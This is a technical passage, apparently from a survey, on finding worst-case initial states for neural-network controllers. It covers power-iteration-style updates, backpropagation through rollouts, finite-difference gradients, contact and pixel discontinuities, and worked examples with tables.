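$$\xi^{k+1}=r\,\frac{\xi^k+\alpha\nabla L_T(\xi^k)}{\|\xi^k+\alpha\nabla L_T(\xi^k)\|}.$$

As $\alpha$ grows, the $\xi^k$ terms become negligible, leaving the closed-form update. *Projected Subgradient Ascent for Convex Maximization* (Felzenszwalb and Lee, 2025) proves the corresponding limit for any closed convex set on which the linear function has a maximum. The limiting update is a version of the conditional gradient (Frank–Wolfe) method that moves all the way to the linear maximiser at each iteration.

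With a finite step size $\alpha$, the projected point falls short of the maximum of the linearised objective by at most $d^2/(2\alpha)$, where $d$ is the diameter of the set. The linearised objective can vary by as much as $\|\nabla L_T\|\,d$ over the set, so the PGD update behaves like the closed-form one when $\alpha\|\nabla L_T\|$ is large compared with $d$. If $T$ shrinks the gradient by a factor of a million, $\alpha$ must be increased manually by the same factor to keep the same behaviour, whereas the closed-form update adjusts automatically.

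However, this update cannot take a short step. If the gradient changes direction sharply between distant states, the search may jump back and forth across the set without settling. Journée, Nesterov and colleagues (2008) use the same update for a problem in statistics in *Generalized power method for sparse principal component analysis*, and prove that a convex objective never decreases from one iteration to the next. Felzenszwalb and Lee prove the same for the PGD update with any step size. Neither result applies to a non-convex $L_T$, which is a good reason to keep the largest value from the whole run (step 4) instead of the last one.

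Adding a multiple of the squared length to the objective can also damp the jumps. Journée and colleagues add this term to quadratic objectives that are not convex. It is constant on the boundary, so it does not move the maxima. For $L_T$ on a ball, adding $\omega\|\xi\|^2$ changes the gradient to $\nabla L_T+2\omega\xi$. The closed-form update then matches the formula above with $\alpha=1/(2\omega)$, so damping reintroduces a step size that has to be tuned.

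### Power iteration and the alignment condition

Control engineers had used a similar search for about 25 years. Havens and colleagues relate their closed-form update to the "alignment condition" in *Numerically Efficient Robustness Analysis of Trajectory Tracking for Nonlinear Systems*, a 1997 paper by Jorge Tierno, Richard Murray, John Doyle and Irene Gregory. A 1995 technical report of the same title applies the algorithm to two flight control examples.

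Gregory and Tierno's *A New Approach to Aircraft Robust Performance Analysis* describes a method for estimating how far noise and uncertain parameters can push an aircraft off a planned path. The program starts with a random disturbance, such as a sequence of wind gusts, and simulates the aircraft forward in time. It then runs a second, linear system, called the adjoint, backward along the same trajectory to compute how strongly the disturbance at each moment affects the total error. Finally, it replaces the disturbance with one that points in the same direction as the adjoint's output, rescaled to the permitted size, and repeats the process with the new disturbance.

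The rescaling works because of a condition that any worst case must satisfy. If a disturbance of fixed size is the worst possible, no small change of direction can increase the error, so the disturbance must already line up with the gradient. For an initial state on an ellipsoid, this condition reads

$$\nabla L_T(\xi)=2\lambda\,C^\top C\,\xi$$

for some number $\lambda$. The closed-form update stays put exactly at the states that satisfy it with $\lambda>0$. Havens and colleagues note that one can treat an initial state as an input that acts only at the first step, which makes their problem a special case of a search over disturbances.

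For a linear closed loop, the update reduces to a standard method of linear algebra. Suppose $T$ steps of the loop multiply the initial state by a matrix $\Phi$. Then $L_T(\xi)=\|\Phi\xi\|^2$, the gradient is $2\Phi^\top\Phi\,\xi$, and with $C=I$ the update is

$$\xi^{k+1}=r\,\frac{\Phi^\top\Phi\,\xi^k}{\|\Phi^\top\Phi\,\xi^k\|}.$$

This is *power iteration*, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix and rescales it. Each multiplication stretches the component along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue the most, so the vector gradually aligns with that eigenvector. Here, that is the direction in which the loop magnifies initial states the most (or shrinks them the least).

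In *An Efficient Algorithm to Compute Norms for Finite Horizon, Linear Time-Varying Systems*, Buch, Arcak and Seiler (2020) analyse the version with disturbances for linear systems whose coefficients change over time. If the disturbance does not feed directly into the measured output, the computed gain never decreases from one iteration to the next and converges to the true maximum, provided that the first disturbance has some component in the worst direction. A randomly chosen first disturbance has such a component with probability 1.

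There is no such proof for nonlinear systems. Tierno notes in *A computational approach to nonlinear system analysis* (1996) that convergence is not guaranteed in general, and relies on tests with simulated systems, where the algorithm did better than other available optimisation methods. One test used an F-16 fighter model with 13 state variables in a climbing turn, subject to gusts of up to 50 feet per second and seven uncertain parameters. Gregory and Tierno compared the algorithm's worst case with 1,280 random simulations: ten for each of the 128 combinations of the seven parameters' extreme values. The algorithm found a larger deviation than any of the simulations, in at most a quarter of the computing time. They stress that this deviation is still only a lower bound on the worst case.

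### A worked example in two dimensions

The cubic system from the previous section has a known ROA, the ellipsoid $\xi^\top M\xi<1$, so we can use it to see how the closed-form update behaves. For $M=\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$, the ROA is an ellipse that reaches 0.5 along the first axis and 1 along the second, so the largest ball inside it has radius 0.5.

Write $q=\xi^\top M\xi$ and $\eta=e^{-2t}$, as before. At $T=100$, $\eta$ is about $2\times10^{-9}$, and inside the ROA $L_T$ is very nearly $\eta\|\xi\|^2/(1-q)$. Differentiating gives

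$$\nabla L_T(\xi)\approx\frac{2\eta}{1-q}\,(I+cM)\,\xi,\qquad c\approx\frac{r^2}{1-q},$$

for a state on the boundary of the ball. With $C=I$, the factor in front cancels and the update becomes

$$\xi^{k+1}=r\,\frac{(I+cM)\,\xi^k}{\|(I+cM)\,\xi^k\|}.$$

This is a power iteration on $I+cM$, except that $c$ changes from one iteration to the next. Each update multiplies the ratio $\xi_1/\xi_2$ by $(1+4c)/(1+c)$, which is always more than 1, so the state turns towards the first axis, where the ROA is narrowest. Starting at 45 degrees with $r=0.45$:

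| Updates | $\xi_1/\xi_2$ | Angle from first axis | $L_T$ (billionths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 45° | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 28° | 1.29 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 14° | 1.85 |
| 3 | 9.8 | 6° | 2.13 |
| limit | ∞ | 0° | 2.20 |

$L_T$ rises at every update, as the theorem of Journée and colleagues guarantees, because $\|\xi\|^2/(1-q)$ is convex inside the ROA. All these values are far below $\delta=0.01$, so the radius 0.45 correctly passes. At $r=0.51$, the same 45-degree start lies inside the ROA, but two updates take it to a state with $q\approx1.03$, whose trajectory diverges, so this radius fails.

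The example also reproduces the effect of the horizon. From the 45-degree start with $r=0.45$, the gradient has length 0.4 at $T=10$ and about $8\times10^{-9}$ at $T=100$. A PGD step with $\alpha=1$ would therefore cover most of the ball's radius at $T=10$ but hardly move the state at $T=100$. The closed-form update turns the state to a ratio of 1.7 at $T=10$ and 1.9 at $T=100$.

### Bad starts and slow searches

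Suppose the search starts at $(0,r)$, on the second axis. Multiplying by $I+cM$ lengthens this vector without changing its direction, and rescaling shortens it again, so with exact gradients the search never leaves the axis. But $(0,r)$ is the best state on the circle, with the lowest $L_T$. Journée and colleagues warn that a search starting at a local minimum stays there. The ROA extends to 1 along the second axis, so this search would accept radii up to about 1, twice the true value.

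A random start avoids the trap because it almost never falls exactly on the axis, and the updates amplify any small deviation. At $r=0.9$, three updates move a state that starts one degree off the axis out of the ROA. At $r=0.51$, the same start needs nine updates, so a program that allowed only five would wrongly accept this radius. Close to the true radius, only a small part of the circle lies outside the ROA, so the search has to turn further to reach it.

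Nearly equal eigenvalues slow the turning of the search direction. If $M=\mathrm{diag}(4,\,3.8)$, each update at $r=0.45$ multiplies the ratio by only about 1.04, so going from 1 to 10 takes about 56 updates instead of about three. This matters little in two dimensions, because the ROA reaches 0.513 along the second axis and even a search stuck there would over-estimate the radius by less than 3%. With many variables, a search that stops early can stop at a mixture of directions, some of them much less dangerous than the worst. For this system, the radius it accepts is then close to one over the square root of the average eigenvalue, with each eigenvalue weighted by its direction's squared share of the mixture.

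A stopping rule can end the power iteration too early when convergence is slow. Buch and colleagues ran their power iteration on a small linear system until the gain rose by less than 0.005 per iteration, and it reached 7.159 after four iterations. They then added a copy of the system scaled to 95%, which leaves the true gain unchanged but creates a second eigenvalue close to the largest. This time the iteration stopped after 14 steps at 7.130, although the gain was still rising slowly.

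On the ball, one random start is enough for this system if the search runs long enough, but on other shapes it may not be. For example, the diamond $|\xi_1|+|\xi_2|\le0.9$ extends outside the ROA at $(0.9,\,0)$ but not at $(0,\,0.9)$. The corner $(0,\,0.9)$ is a true local maximum, because moving away from it along either edge brings the state closer to the equilibrium. For starts spread evenly along the edges, the $p=1$ rule sends about 26% to this corner or its mirror image, where they stay, so the search wrongly passes the radius. The other starts either fail at once or jump to a failing corner.

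This is why Havens and colleagues suggest running the search from several random states and taking the worst result. If a share $s$ of starts leads to a failure, $k$ independent starts all miss it with probability $(1-s)^k$. For the diamond, $s$ is about 0.74, so using five starts instead of one cuts the chance of missing a failure from 26% to roughly 0.1%. If only one start in a thousand led to a failure, a hundred starts would still miss it about 90% of the time.

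## Computing the gradient when the model is known

Both updates use the gradient $\nabla L_T$. If the formulas for the law of motion $f$, the observation $h$ and the policy $K$ are known, the chain rule gives this gradient exactly.

Write the closed loop as $\tilde f(x)=f(x,K(h(x)))$, and let $J_t$ be its Jacobian at $x(t)$, the matrix of derivatives of each component of the next state with respect to each component of the current one. A small change $d$ in the initial state becomes $J_0d$ after one step, $J_1J_0d$ after two and $J_{T-1}\cdots J_0d$ at step $T$. The derivative of $\|x(T)\|^2$ with respect to $x(T)$ is $2x(T)$, so

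$$\nabla L_T(\xi)=J_0^\top J_1^\top\cdots J_{T-1}^\top\,2x(T).$$

Multiplying from the left would mean multiplying whole matrices together. Starting from the right, every product is a matrix times a vector, which is much cheaper. *Backpropagation* works from the right:

1. Run the closed loop forward from $\xi$ and store the states.
2. Set $p(T)=2x(T)$.
3. For $t=T-1$ down to $0$, compute $p(t)=J_t^\top p(t+1)$.

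The last vector, $p(0)$, is $\nabla L_T(\xi)$. Havens and colleagues state this result as a lemma and call $p(t)$ the *costate* (unrelated to the exponent $p$ of the candidate sets). Each costate is the gradient of $L_T$ with respect to the state at step $t$. Gregory and Tierno's adjoint system, which runs backward along an aircraft's trajectory, serves the same purpose.

The closed loop $x(t+1)=x(t)^2$ has a single state variable and the ROA $-1<x<1$. Starting from $\xi=0.5$, the next two states are $x(1)=0.25$ and $x(2)=0.0625$, so $p(2)=2x(2)=0.125$. The derivative of $x^2$ is $2x$, which is 0.5 at $x(1)$ and 1 at $x(0)$, so $p(1)=0.5\times0.125=0.0625$ and $p(0)=1\times0.0625=0.0625$. Differentiating $L_2=\xi^8$ directly gives the same value, $8\xi^7=8/128=0.0625$.

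### Time, memory and the size of the network

Computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, however many state variables there are. The backward pass typically takes a few times as much computation as the forward pass. Estimating the gradient by nudging each variable in turn takes 1,001 rollouts for a system with a thousand variables.

Memory use grows in proportion to $T$, because the backward pass needs the Jacobian at every state along the trajectory. The pendulum needs little memory, but a detailed robot simulator can run out. Kučera and Zimmermann (2026), in *Ostrich*, simulated a wheeled robot driving past a box for six seconds. One of the programs they tested was MJX, a version of the MuJoCo simulator that automatically applies the chain rule to each of its operations. MJX took 3,000 time steps and had to record every iteration of its contact solver, so eight parallel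 simulations exhausted a 24-gigabyte graphics card. With checkpointing, which stores only some of the states and recomputes the rest during the backward pass, the same card could hold 4,096 simulations.

Large networks are not especially difficult to handle. A layer that connects 1,024 units to 1,024 others takes about a million multiplications in the forward pass and about as many to carry the costate back. The proof technique of Yin and colleagues has to bound every unit's behaviour over a whole region, so its constraints grow with the network. Backpropagation needs only each unit's slope at the inputs that occur along one trajectory. Havens and colleagues state that backpropagation scales easily to policies with more than a thousand neurons. However, they ran their main experiments with gradients estimated from nudged rollouts, so evidence on how backpropagation behaves in long simulations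 must come from other work.

### Gradients that vanish or explode

In the squaring example, $L_T=\xi^{2^{T+1}}$, so the gradient has a formula for every horizon:

| Initial state $\xi$ | $T=2$ | $T=6$ | $T=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | $8\times10^{-37}$ | $10^{-305}$ |
| 0.9 | 3.8 | 0.0002 | $2\times10^{-44}$ |
| 0.99 | 7.5 | 36 | 0.04 |
| 0.999 | 7.9 | 113 | 368 |
| 1 (edge of the ROA) | 8 | 128 | 1,024 |

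The gradient vanishes well inside the ROA. This system converges unusually fast, but slower systems show the same effect. If a loop shrinks its state by 10% per step, the final state and the product of Jacobians both shrink at that rate, so the gradient falls by 19% per step and by a factor of more than a billion over 100 steps. The closed-form update still works until the numbers become too small for the computer to represent. For $\xi=0.5$ this happens at $T=10$, where the computed gradient is exactly zero and so has no direction.

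Near the edge, the gradient grows for many steps before it shrinks, and on the edge itself it never stops growing. Fisher (2025), in *Computing Safety Margins of Parameterized Nonlinear Systems for Vulnerability Assessment*, proves a corresponding result for a large class of smooth systems. Inside the ROA, the derivative of the trajectory with respect to the initial state stays bounded over all time, and it has no bound at almost every point of the boundary. (The theorem covers other parameters too.)

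The pendulum shows why. A rod at rest at about 72 degrees, where the motor can only just hold it, is in unstable balance. A rollout that starts very close to the edge of the ROA can stay near this balance point for many steps, and each of those steps magnifies the effect of small differences in the initial state. *Hausdorff Continuity of Region of Attraction Boundary Under Parameter Variation* (2020) argues that the time spent near such a point should grow without limit as the start approaches the edge.

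Fisher and Hiskens (2025), in *Determining Disturbance Recovery Conditions by Inverse Sensitivity Minimization*, use this growth to locate the boundary by searching for parameters at which the sensitivity becomes infinite. Fisher reports that on a power-grid model with 312 state variables, the method found the nearest boundary point in a space of 86 parameters in 39 iterations, to a tolerance of 0.001. If the parameters are the coordinates of the initial state and the search measures distance from the equilibrium, the distance it finds is the radius of the largest ball inside the ROA, which Havens and colleagues estimate with $C=I$. Fisher's convergence guarantee holds only for searches that start close enough to the boundary, and the method also requires second derivatives of the trajectory.

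Chaotic motion makes gradients explode over whole regions, not just near an edge. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially on average, and so do the products of Jacobians. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, backpropagated through a simulated walking robot and found that the gradient's variance grew exponentially with the number of steps. *Data-driven Random-feature Approximation of Koopman Generators of Nonlinear Continuous-time Systems* (2026) traces the growth to the dynamics themselves, so a better numerical solver does not help.

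Over short horizons, such gradients can still be accurate. *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models* (2026) compares backpropagated gradients with the effects of actual nudges to a climate model. The correlation was 0.91 for 7-day runs and 0.87 for 14-day runs, but the gradients became noisy for longer runs.

Chaos outside the ROA does little harm to an ROA search, since the search can stop at the first failing state. Chaos inside the ROA is harder to handle, as when a controller lets a two-link pole tumble before catching it. The gradient may then be correct at the current state but useless a thousandth of a radian away.

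One remedy from reinforcement learning transfers poorly to the search for initial states. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) cuts long rollouts into short segments and uses a trained network to estimate what happens after each cut. This suits policy training because the policy's weights act at every step. An initial state acts only through the first step, so information about anything after the first segment could reach its gradient only through the trained estimate. Havens and colleagues instead recommend a moderate $T$, because a shorter horizon smooths $L_T$ but one that is too short makes the finite-horizon ROA inaccurate.

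### Torque limits, kinks and collisions

Once the pendulum's motor reaches its 0.7 Nm limit, a slightly larger command from the network changes nothing, so the derivative of the torque is zero. This is the correct value. The costate still passes through the remaining terms of the Jacobian,

$$J_t=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.02\\[2pt] 0.02\,\tfrac{g}{l}\cos\theta(t) & 1-0.02\,\tfrac{\mu}{ml^2}\end{pmatrix},$$

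which contain gravity and friction but nothing of the network. If the motor stays at its limit for the whole rollout, the gradient carries no information about how the network would respond to a different state. A slightly different start might bring the motor off its limit in time, and the gradient can't reveal this.

Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Their slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, where the derivative does not exist. Software assigns a value there, and a random initial state almost never puts a unit's input exactly at zero. The jumps still affect the search, because a gradient computed on one side of a jump may poorly approximate the gradient on the other.

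Collisions can produce gradients with the wrong sign. Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* with a point that moves down at speed 1, without gravity, and bounces off a surface with no loss of speed. A higher start delays the bounce, so the point ends up lower, and the true derivative of its final height with respect to its initial height is $-1$. A simulation with fixed time steps reverses the velocity at one step. A tiny increase in the initial height usually doesn't change which step that is, so the simulated path shifts up and the computed derivative is $+1$. Smaller time steps don't correct the sign.

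Shorter time steps help in simulators that treat contact as a very stiff spring, but they slow the simulation. Paulus and colleagues therefore shorten the steps only where the contact requires it. After they also smoothed the collision detection, their gradients nearly matched those estimated by changing the inputs slightly and rerunning the simulation. Bodies that never touch also have no effect on each other, so the gradient does not show that a slightly different start would cause a collision. To address this, they add small artificial forces between separated bodies, but only in the backward pass.

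Contact remains difficult in current software. Kučera and Zimmermann surveyed six differentiable simulators and found none that gave clean gradients through stiff contact with a box. They then used gradients to plan how a robot should drive past the box and stop at a target. The plan succeeded in all 25 trials with their own simulator, compared with 16% for MJX and 8% for a spring-based simulator, whose gradients were no longer finite beyond about two seconds. On rough terrain, even their own simulator produced a costate that grew by a factor of about 1.13 per step, or about four million over the 125-step run. The full gradient gave no usable direction, so they held the contact geometry fixed within each step of the backward pass. After this change, 45 of 50 runs ended with an average tracking error below half a metre.

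Averaging can also make contact gradients less erratic. Aditya, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bundled Contact Gradients*, simulate several slightly shifted versions of each stiff contact and continue from their average, and the policies they trained this way worked on a real humanoid robot. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, found that on standard robotics tasks, controlling the variance of the gradients was enough, without explicitly detecting discontinuities. Both results concern training, where the aim is good behaviour on average. In a search for the worst state, averaging could smooth away a narrow failing region.

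A bad gradient cannot create a false failure as long as an unmodified rollout confirms the failure. The artificial forces of Paulus and colleagues meet this condition because they do not change the forward pass. The averaging of Aditya and colleagues also changes the forward pass, so an engineer would have to rerun any failing state without it.

### An earlier search with linearised models

Backpropagation through a closed loop with a neural network predates the work of Havens and colleagues. Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, used it for *falsification*, the search for a run that violates a stated requirement. The requirement can be any formula in signal temporal logic, a language for conditions such as "the pressure stays between these limits from second 30 to second 35". Software assigns each run a robustness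 value, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it violates it. The magnitude of the value measures the margin by which the run meets or violates the requirement.

The robustness value is not differentiable, so they replace it with a distance. For a given run, the software identifies the critical time $t_*$ and a point $r_*$ that the state would have to reach at that time to violate the requirement. The search then reduces $\tfrac12\|x(t_*)-r_*\|^2$. In continuous time, the costate $\lambda$ obeys

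$$\lambda(t_*)=x(t_*)-r_*,\qquad \dot\lambda=-A(t)^\top\lambda,$$

where $A(t)$ is the matrix of a linear approximation to the closed loop around the current run. The method is "gray-box" because it needs only these approximations at sample times, not the equations themselves, and it interpolates between them. Simulink, a widely used modelling program, can supply them. The search moves the initial state along $-\lambda(0)$ and adjusts any external input in a similar way.

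Yaghoubi and Fainekos also handle controllers with memory. A recurrent network has internal states that carry information from one step to the next, and they add these to the state of the machine so that the costate covers both. Havens and colleagues caution that backpropagation may no longer work when the action depends on past observations and actions. The gradient can still be computed through the memory if its equations are available, but a controller that uses a camera would also require derivatives of the image.

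Their main test was a steam condenser with five state variables, controlled by a recurrent network with six. The steam flow could vary between 3.99 and 4.01, and the pressure had to stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five of 35 seconds. The search varied the flow over time, not the initial state. Starting from three constant flows, the gradient search alone reduced the robustness from about 0.2 to below 0.0004 but never found a violation. They then combined it with random sampling and with simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse point in order to escape a local optimum. Each method had 50 runs of at most 60 seconds:

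| Search method | Runs that found a violation | Average number of simulations | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 | 600 | over 60 s |
| Simulated annealing | 0 | 600 | over 60 s |
| Random sampling with gradients | 50 | 87 | 15.8 s |
| Simulated annealing with gradients | 50 | 62 | 13.1 s |

The violations were tiny, with an average robustness of about $-0.002$, which helps explain why random search missed them. This is only one system with a narrow range of inputs, but the difference is large and supports using several random starts alongside the gradient. The following year, the condenser became one of six benchmarks in a falsification competition, according to *2019 ARCH.Category Report Falsification* (2019).

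The method assumes smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU networks. The computation needed for the linear approximations grows in proportion to the number of layers without memory, while the size of the matrices grows with the square of the number of states. Yaghoubi and Fainekos note that one can also obtain the matrices by perturbing a black-box model numerically, but they recommend computing them analytically for Simulink models because it is faster and more accurate.

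## Using only a simulator, and controllers that see through a camera

Backpropagation needs derivatives of every part of the closed loop, and many simulators supply none, especially for the images of a simulated camera. For such cases Havens and colleagues estimate the gradient from rollouts alone. They nudge one coordinate of the initial state by a small amount $\epsilon$, rerun the simulation and divide the change in $L_T$ by $\epsilon$:

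$$\Gamma_j=\frac{L_T(\xi+\epsilon e_j)-L_T(\xi)}{\epsilon},$$

where $e_j$ has a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. The vector $\Gamma$ then replaces $\nabla L_T$ in either update. For $n$ state coordinates, one estimate takes $n+1$ rollouts: one from $\xi$ and one from each nudged state. That makes three for the pendulum and seven for the cart with two linked poles.

For the squaring loop $x(t+1)=x(t)^2$, the exact gradient of $L_2$ at $\xi=0.5$ is 0.0625. With $\epsilon=0.01$ the estimate is $(0.51^8-0.5^8)/0.01\approx0.0671$, about 7% too high.

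The method needs only a *black-box simulator*, a program that returns rollouts without exposing its equations or derivatives. Torque limits, collisions and policies with memory need no special treatment. Finite differences can also correct the wrong sign that backpropagation gives for a bouncing point. A nudge much smaller than the distance the point travels in one time step usually leaves the bounce at the same step and gives $+1$, the same wrong value as backpropagation. If the nudge equals the distance travelled in several whole steps, the bounce moves by that many steps and the estimate is $-1$, the true value.

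Each nudged rollout also tests an initial state, so a program should check all $n+1$ values of $L_T$ for failures. Nudging a boundary state away from the equilibrium can move it slightly outside the candidate set, where a failure does not count against the set. For a ball, nudging each coordinate towards zero avoids this.

### Two numbers instead of 42,336

The number of rollouts needed for each gradient depends on how many variables the search changes, not on the size of the images. For the pendulum's camera policy, a gradient requires three rollouts, even though the policy takes 42,336 numbers as input at every step.

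Havens and colleagues point out that an attack on the pixels themselves would lose this advantage. Estimating a gradient for just the first two images would take 42,337 rollouts. An attacker who could alter every new image in a 200-step rollout would have about 4.2 million numbers to vary. Attacks on image classifiers avoid this computation by using backpropagation.

Havens and colleagues do not report how many restarts or iterations they used, so these numbers are only an illustration. Ten bisection steps, with ten restarts per step, 20 iterations per restart and three rollouts per iteration, require 6,000 rollouts. If each rollout lasts 200 steps, as in their experiments on the cart with one pole, the simulator has to render 1.2 million images. The six-variable cart with two poles needs seven rollouts per iteration, so the same schedule takes 14,000 rollouts and 2.8 million images.

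The nudged rollouts for one gradient can run in parallel, and so can the restarts. Iterations and bisection steps depend on earlier results, so the schedule still needs up to 200 batches in sequence.

The number of simulator runs becomes a problem when rendering is slow or the search has many coordinates. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests a robot arm in a photorealistic simulator that takes about 83 seconds per run. Each scenario has 19 parameters, including the positions of objects and the pose of the camera. The same schedule would take 40,000 runs, or 38 days if run one after another.

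### How large a nudge

The best $\epsilon$ balances two errors. The first is truncation error, which arises because $L_T$ curves between the two states. For a one-sided difference, it is about $\tfrac12\epsilon$ times the second derivative, so it grows with $\epsilon$. The second comes from errors in the computed values of $L_T$, which a small $\epsilon$ magnifies. If each value is off by up to $\nu$, the estimate can be off by $2\nu/\epsilon$.

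A *central difference* runs the simulation from both sides and computes $[L_T(\xi+\epsilon e_j)-L_T(\xi-\epsilon e_j)]/(2\epsilon)$. The second-derivative terms cancel, so the truncation error shrinks with $\epsilon^2$. In the squaring example it gives 0.0627, which is 0.3% too high instead of 7%. Shu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Physics, Different Gradients*, a survey of differentiable simulation, give the resulting best error for a smooth, well-scaled function as roughly $\nu^{2/3}$. The corresponding figure for a one-sided difference is $\nu^{1/2}$. If the function and its derivatives are all about 1 in size, the orders of magnitude are:

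| Error in each value of $L_T$ | One-sided: best $\epsilon$ | One-sided: error | Central: best $\epsilon$ | Central: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-16}$ (double precision) | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-8}$ | $5\times10^{-6}$ | $2\times10^{-11}$ |
| $10^{-7}$ (single precision) | $3\times10^{-4}$ | $3\times10^{-4}$ | 0.005 | $2\times10^{-5}$ |
| $10^{-3}$ (illustrative, for coarse images) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

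Rounding errors can grow over a long rollout to well beyond the precision of a single operation. When Shu and colleagues simulated a chain of masses and springs in single and double precision, the two values of the loss differed by about two parts in 10,000 after 80 steps. If independent errors of that size affected each rollout, the best nudge for a one-sided finite difference would be about 0.01.

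Near the edge of the ROA, $L_T$ curves so sharply that a nudge of that size is far too large. In the squaring loop with $T=9$, the true gradient at $\xi=1$ is 1,024, but a one-sided difference with $\epsilon=0.01$ gives about 2.7 million. No single $\epsilon$ suits every initial state, so it makes sense to try a range of step sizes, as Shu and colleagues recommend when checking a gradient.

### Pixels make the response stepwise

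A digital image stores each colour as a whole number, usually from 0 to 255. A tiny change in the rod's angle may therefore leave every pixel unchanged, and the policy then applies exactly the same torque. A slightly larger change may alter a few pixels at once and make the torque jump.

Suppose the rod is 30 pixels long in the image and the renderer does not blend colours at edges. The rod must then rotate by about 1.9 degrees to move its tip by one pixel. Pixels elsewhere along the rod change at other angles, so the policy's response is a step function of the rod's angle, with many uneven steps.

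If $\epsilon$ is much smaller than a step, the policy may receive the same images for a while in the nudged rollout, and the estimate then misses part of the network's response. If the nudge crosses a step, dividing by $\epsilon$ turns a small jump into a huge slope. An $\epsilon$ that spans many steps averages over them, so a camera controller may need a nudge of about a degree, even though a millionth of a degree would be enough if rounding were the only concern.

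The steps also affect convergence. If all states very close to upright produce the same image, the policy applies the same torque in all of them. An upright rod is unstable without corrections, so it drifts until a pixel changes and the policy reacts. The rod may stay within a fraction of a degree of upright but almost never converge to it, so almost no initial state belongs to the ROA in the strict sense. The threshold $\delta$ allows for this wobble. But for initial states well inside the recoverable region, $L_T$ at a large $T$ mostly measures the wobble, and its gradient carries little information about where the failures are. This is another reason to choose a moderate horizon.

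### One-sided, central and random differences

Central differences take nearly twice as many rollouts as one-sided ones. When $n$ is large, we can use fewer rollouts by nudging the whole state along $m$ randomly chosen directions, measuring the slope along each and combining the results.

| Method | Rollouts per gradient | $n=2$ | $n=6$ | $n=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | $n+1$ | 3 | 7 | 1,001 |
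| Central, with a rollout from $\xi$ | $2n+1$ | 5 | 13 | 2,001 |
| $m$ random directions, one-sided | $m+1$ | any $m$ | any $m$ | any $m$ |

The closed-form update works poorly with random directions. With a single direction and a ball as the candidate set, the gradient estimate points either along that direction or against it, and the update jumps to the boundary that way, so the search becomes random sampling with a choice of sign. With $m$ perpendicular directions in $n$ dimensions, the typical cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is $\sqrt{m/n}$, or about 0.32 for 100 directions in a thousand dimensions. The PGD update can average out these errors over many short steps.

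Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, analyse these gradient approximations for noisy functions. Their convergence results for the two random-direction schemes rely on conditions that hold only with some probability at each iteration. A pendulum or cart-pole has only a few coordinates, so random directions save too few rollouts to justify the extra noise.

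One-sided differences can accidentally free a search that starts on the second axis of the cubic system with $M=\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$, where exact gradients and central differences leave it stuck. $L_T$ is the same on both sides of the axis, so the two values in a central difference cancel. A one-sided difference compares the state on the axis with a state beside it, where $L_T$ is slightly higher, so it gives a small slope instead of zero. At $r=0.9$ with $\epsilon=0.0001$, this error tilts the state by about 0.01 degrees in the first update. Later updates amplify the tilt, and the seventh update moves the state out of the ROA.

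The same error shifts the search slightly away from a true maximum, by an amount proportional to $\epsilon$. Since $L_T$ is flat along the boundary at a smooth maximum, this shift lowers $L_T$ very little. A random start still moves the search off the axis more reliably than an error whose size depends on $\epsilon$.

### What the camera has to keep fixed

The search remains two-dimensional only if the scene is static, each state always produces the same image, and a fixed rule fills the policy's memory at the first step.

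This last rule matters because a two-image policy needs a previous image at step 0, and there is none. A program might copy the first image, which makes a moving rod look motionless, or render the rod where it would have been one step earlier. If someone pushes a robot that is already balancing, the previous image shows it upright. A wrong first torque can change the pendulum's velocity by up to 0.75 radians per second in one 0.02-second step, enough to decide the outcome near the edge of the ROA. An engineer should therefore choose the rule that matches the situation the estimate is for.

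Each relaxed assumption adds coordinates to the search:

| What may vary | Extra coordinates for the pendulum | Rollouts per one-sided gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the initial state | 0 | 3 |
| Brightness and direction of one lamp, constant during a rollout | 3 | 6 |
| Starting memory of an observer that estimates angle and velocity | 2 | 5 |
| Brightness that flickers at each of 200 steps | 200 | 203 |
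| Independent noise on every new pixel for 200 steps | 4,233,600 | 4,233,603 |

The lamp's settings do not converge to zero, so $L_T$ should still measure only the angle and velocity. The settings also need separate limits, because the lamp's brightness does not affect the distance to the equilibrium. An *observer* is the part of a controller that estimates the state from past measurements. If the controller always resets this estimate before it starts, the observer adds no variables to the search.

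If the simulation is noisy, replaying one fixed random sequence in every rollout avoids the extra coordinates. This makes $L_T$ deterministic again, but the result applies only to that sequence. Fresh noise in each rollout makes the gradient estimate unreliable, because it divides random differences between two runs by $\epsilon$.

### Differentiating the renderer

When many quantities are uncertain, backpropagation becomes attractive again, but the gradient must then pass through the images. A *differentiable renderer* computes how each pixel changes when objects, lights or the camera move. The main difficulty is occlusion. A pixel at the edge of the rod shows either the rod or the background, so as the rod moves, the pixel's colour stays constant until the edge crosses it, then jumps. The plain derivative is zero almost everywhere and does not capture the jump, so these renderers smooth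 the edges or treat them separately.

Training can fail when gradients pass through both the physics simulator and a renderer. You, Liu and Abraham (2025) trained camera-based policies this way in *Accelerating Visual-Policy Learning through Parallel Differentiable Simulation*. The method worked on two planar tasks, including a cart-pole. On a four-legged robot and a humanoid moving in three dimensions, the gradient's length could exceed $10^{15}$, and the robots failed to learn to walk. Leaving the renderer out of the backward pass gave better policies for these two robots and used a fifth to a third of the memory.

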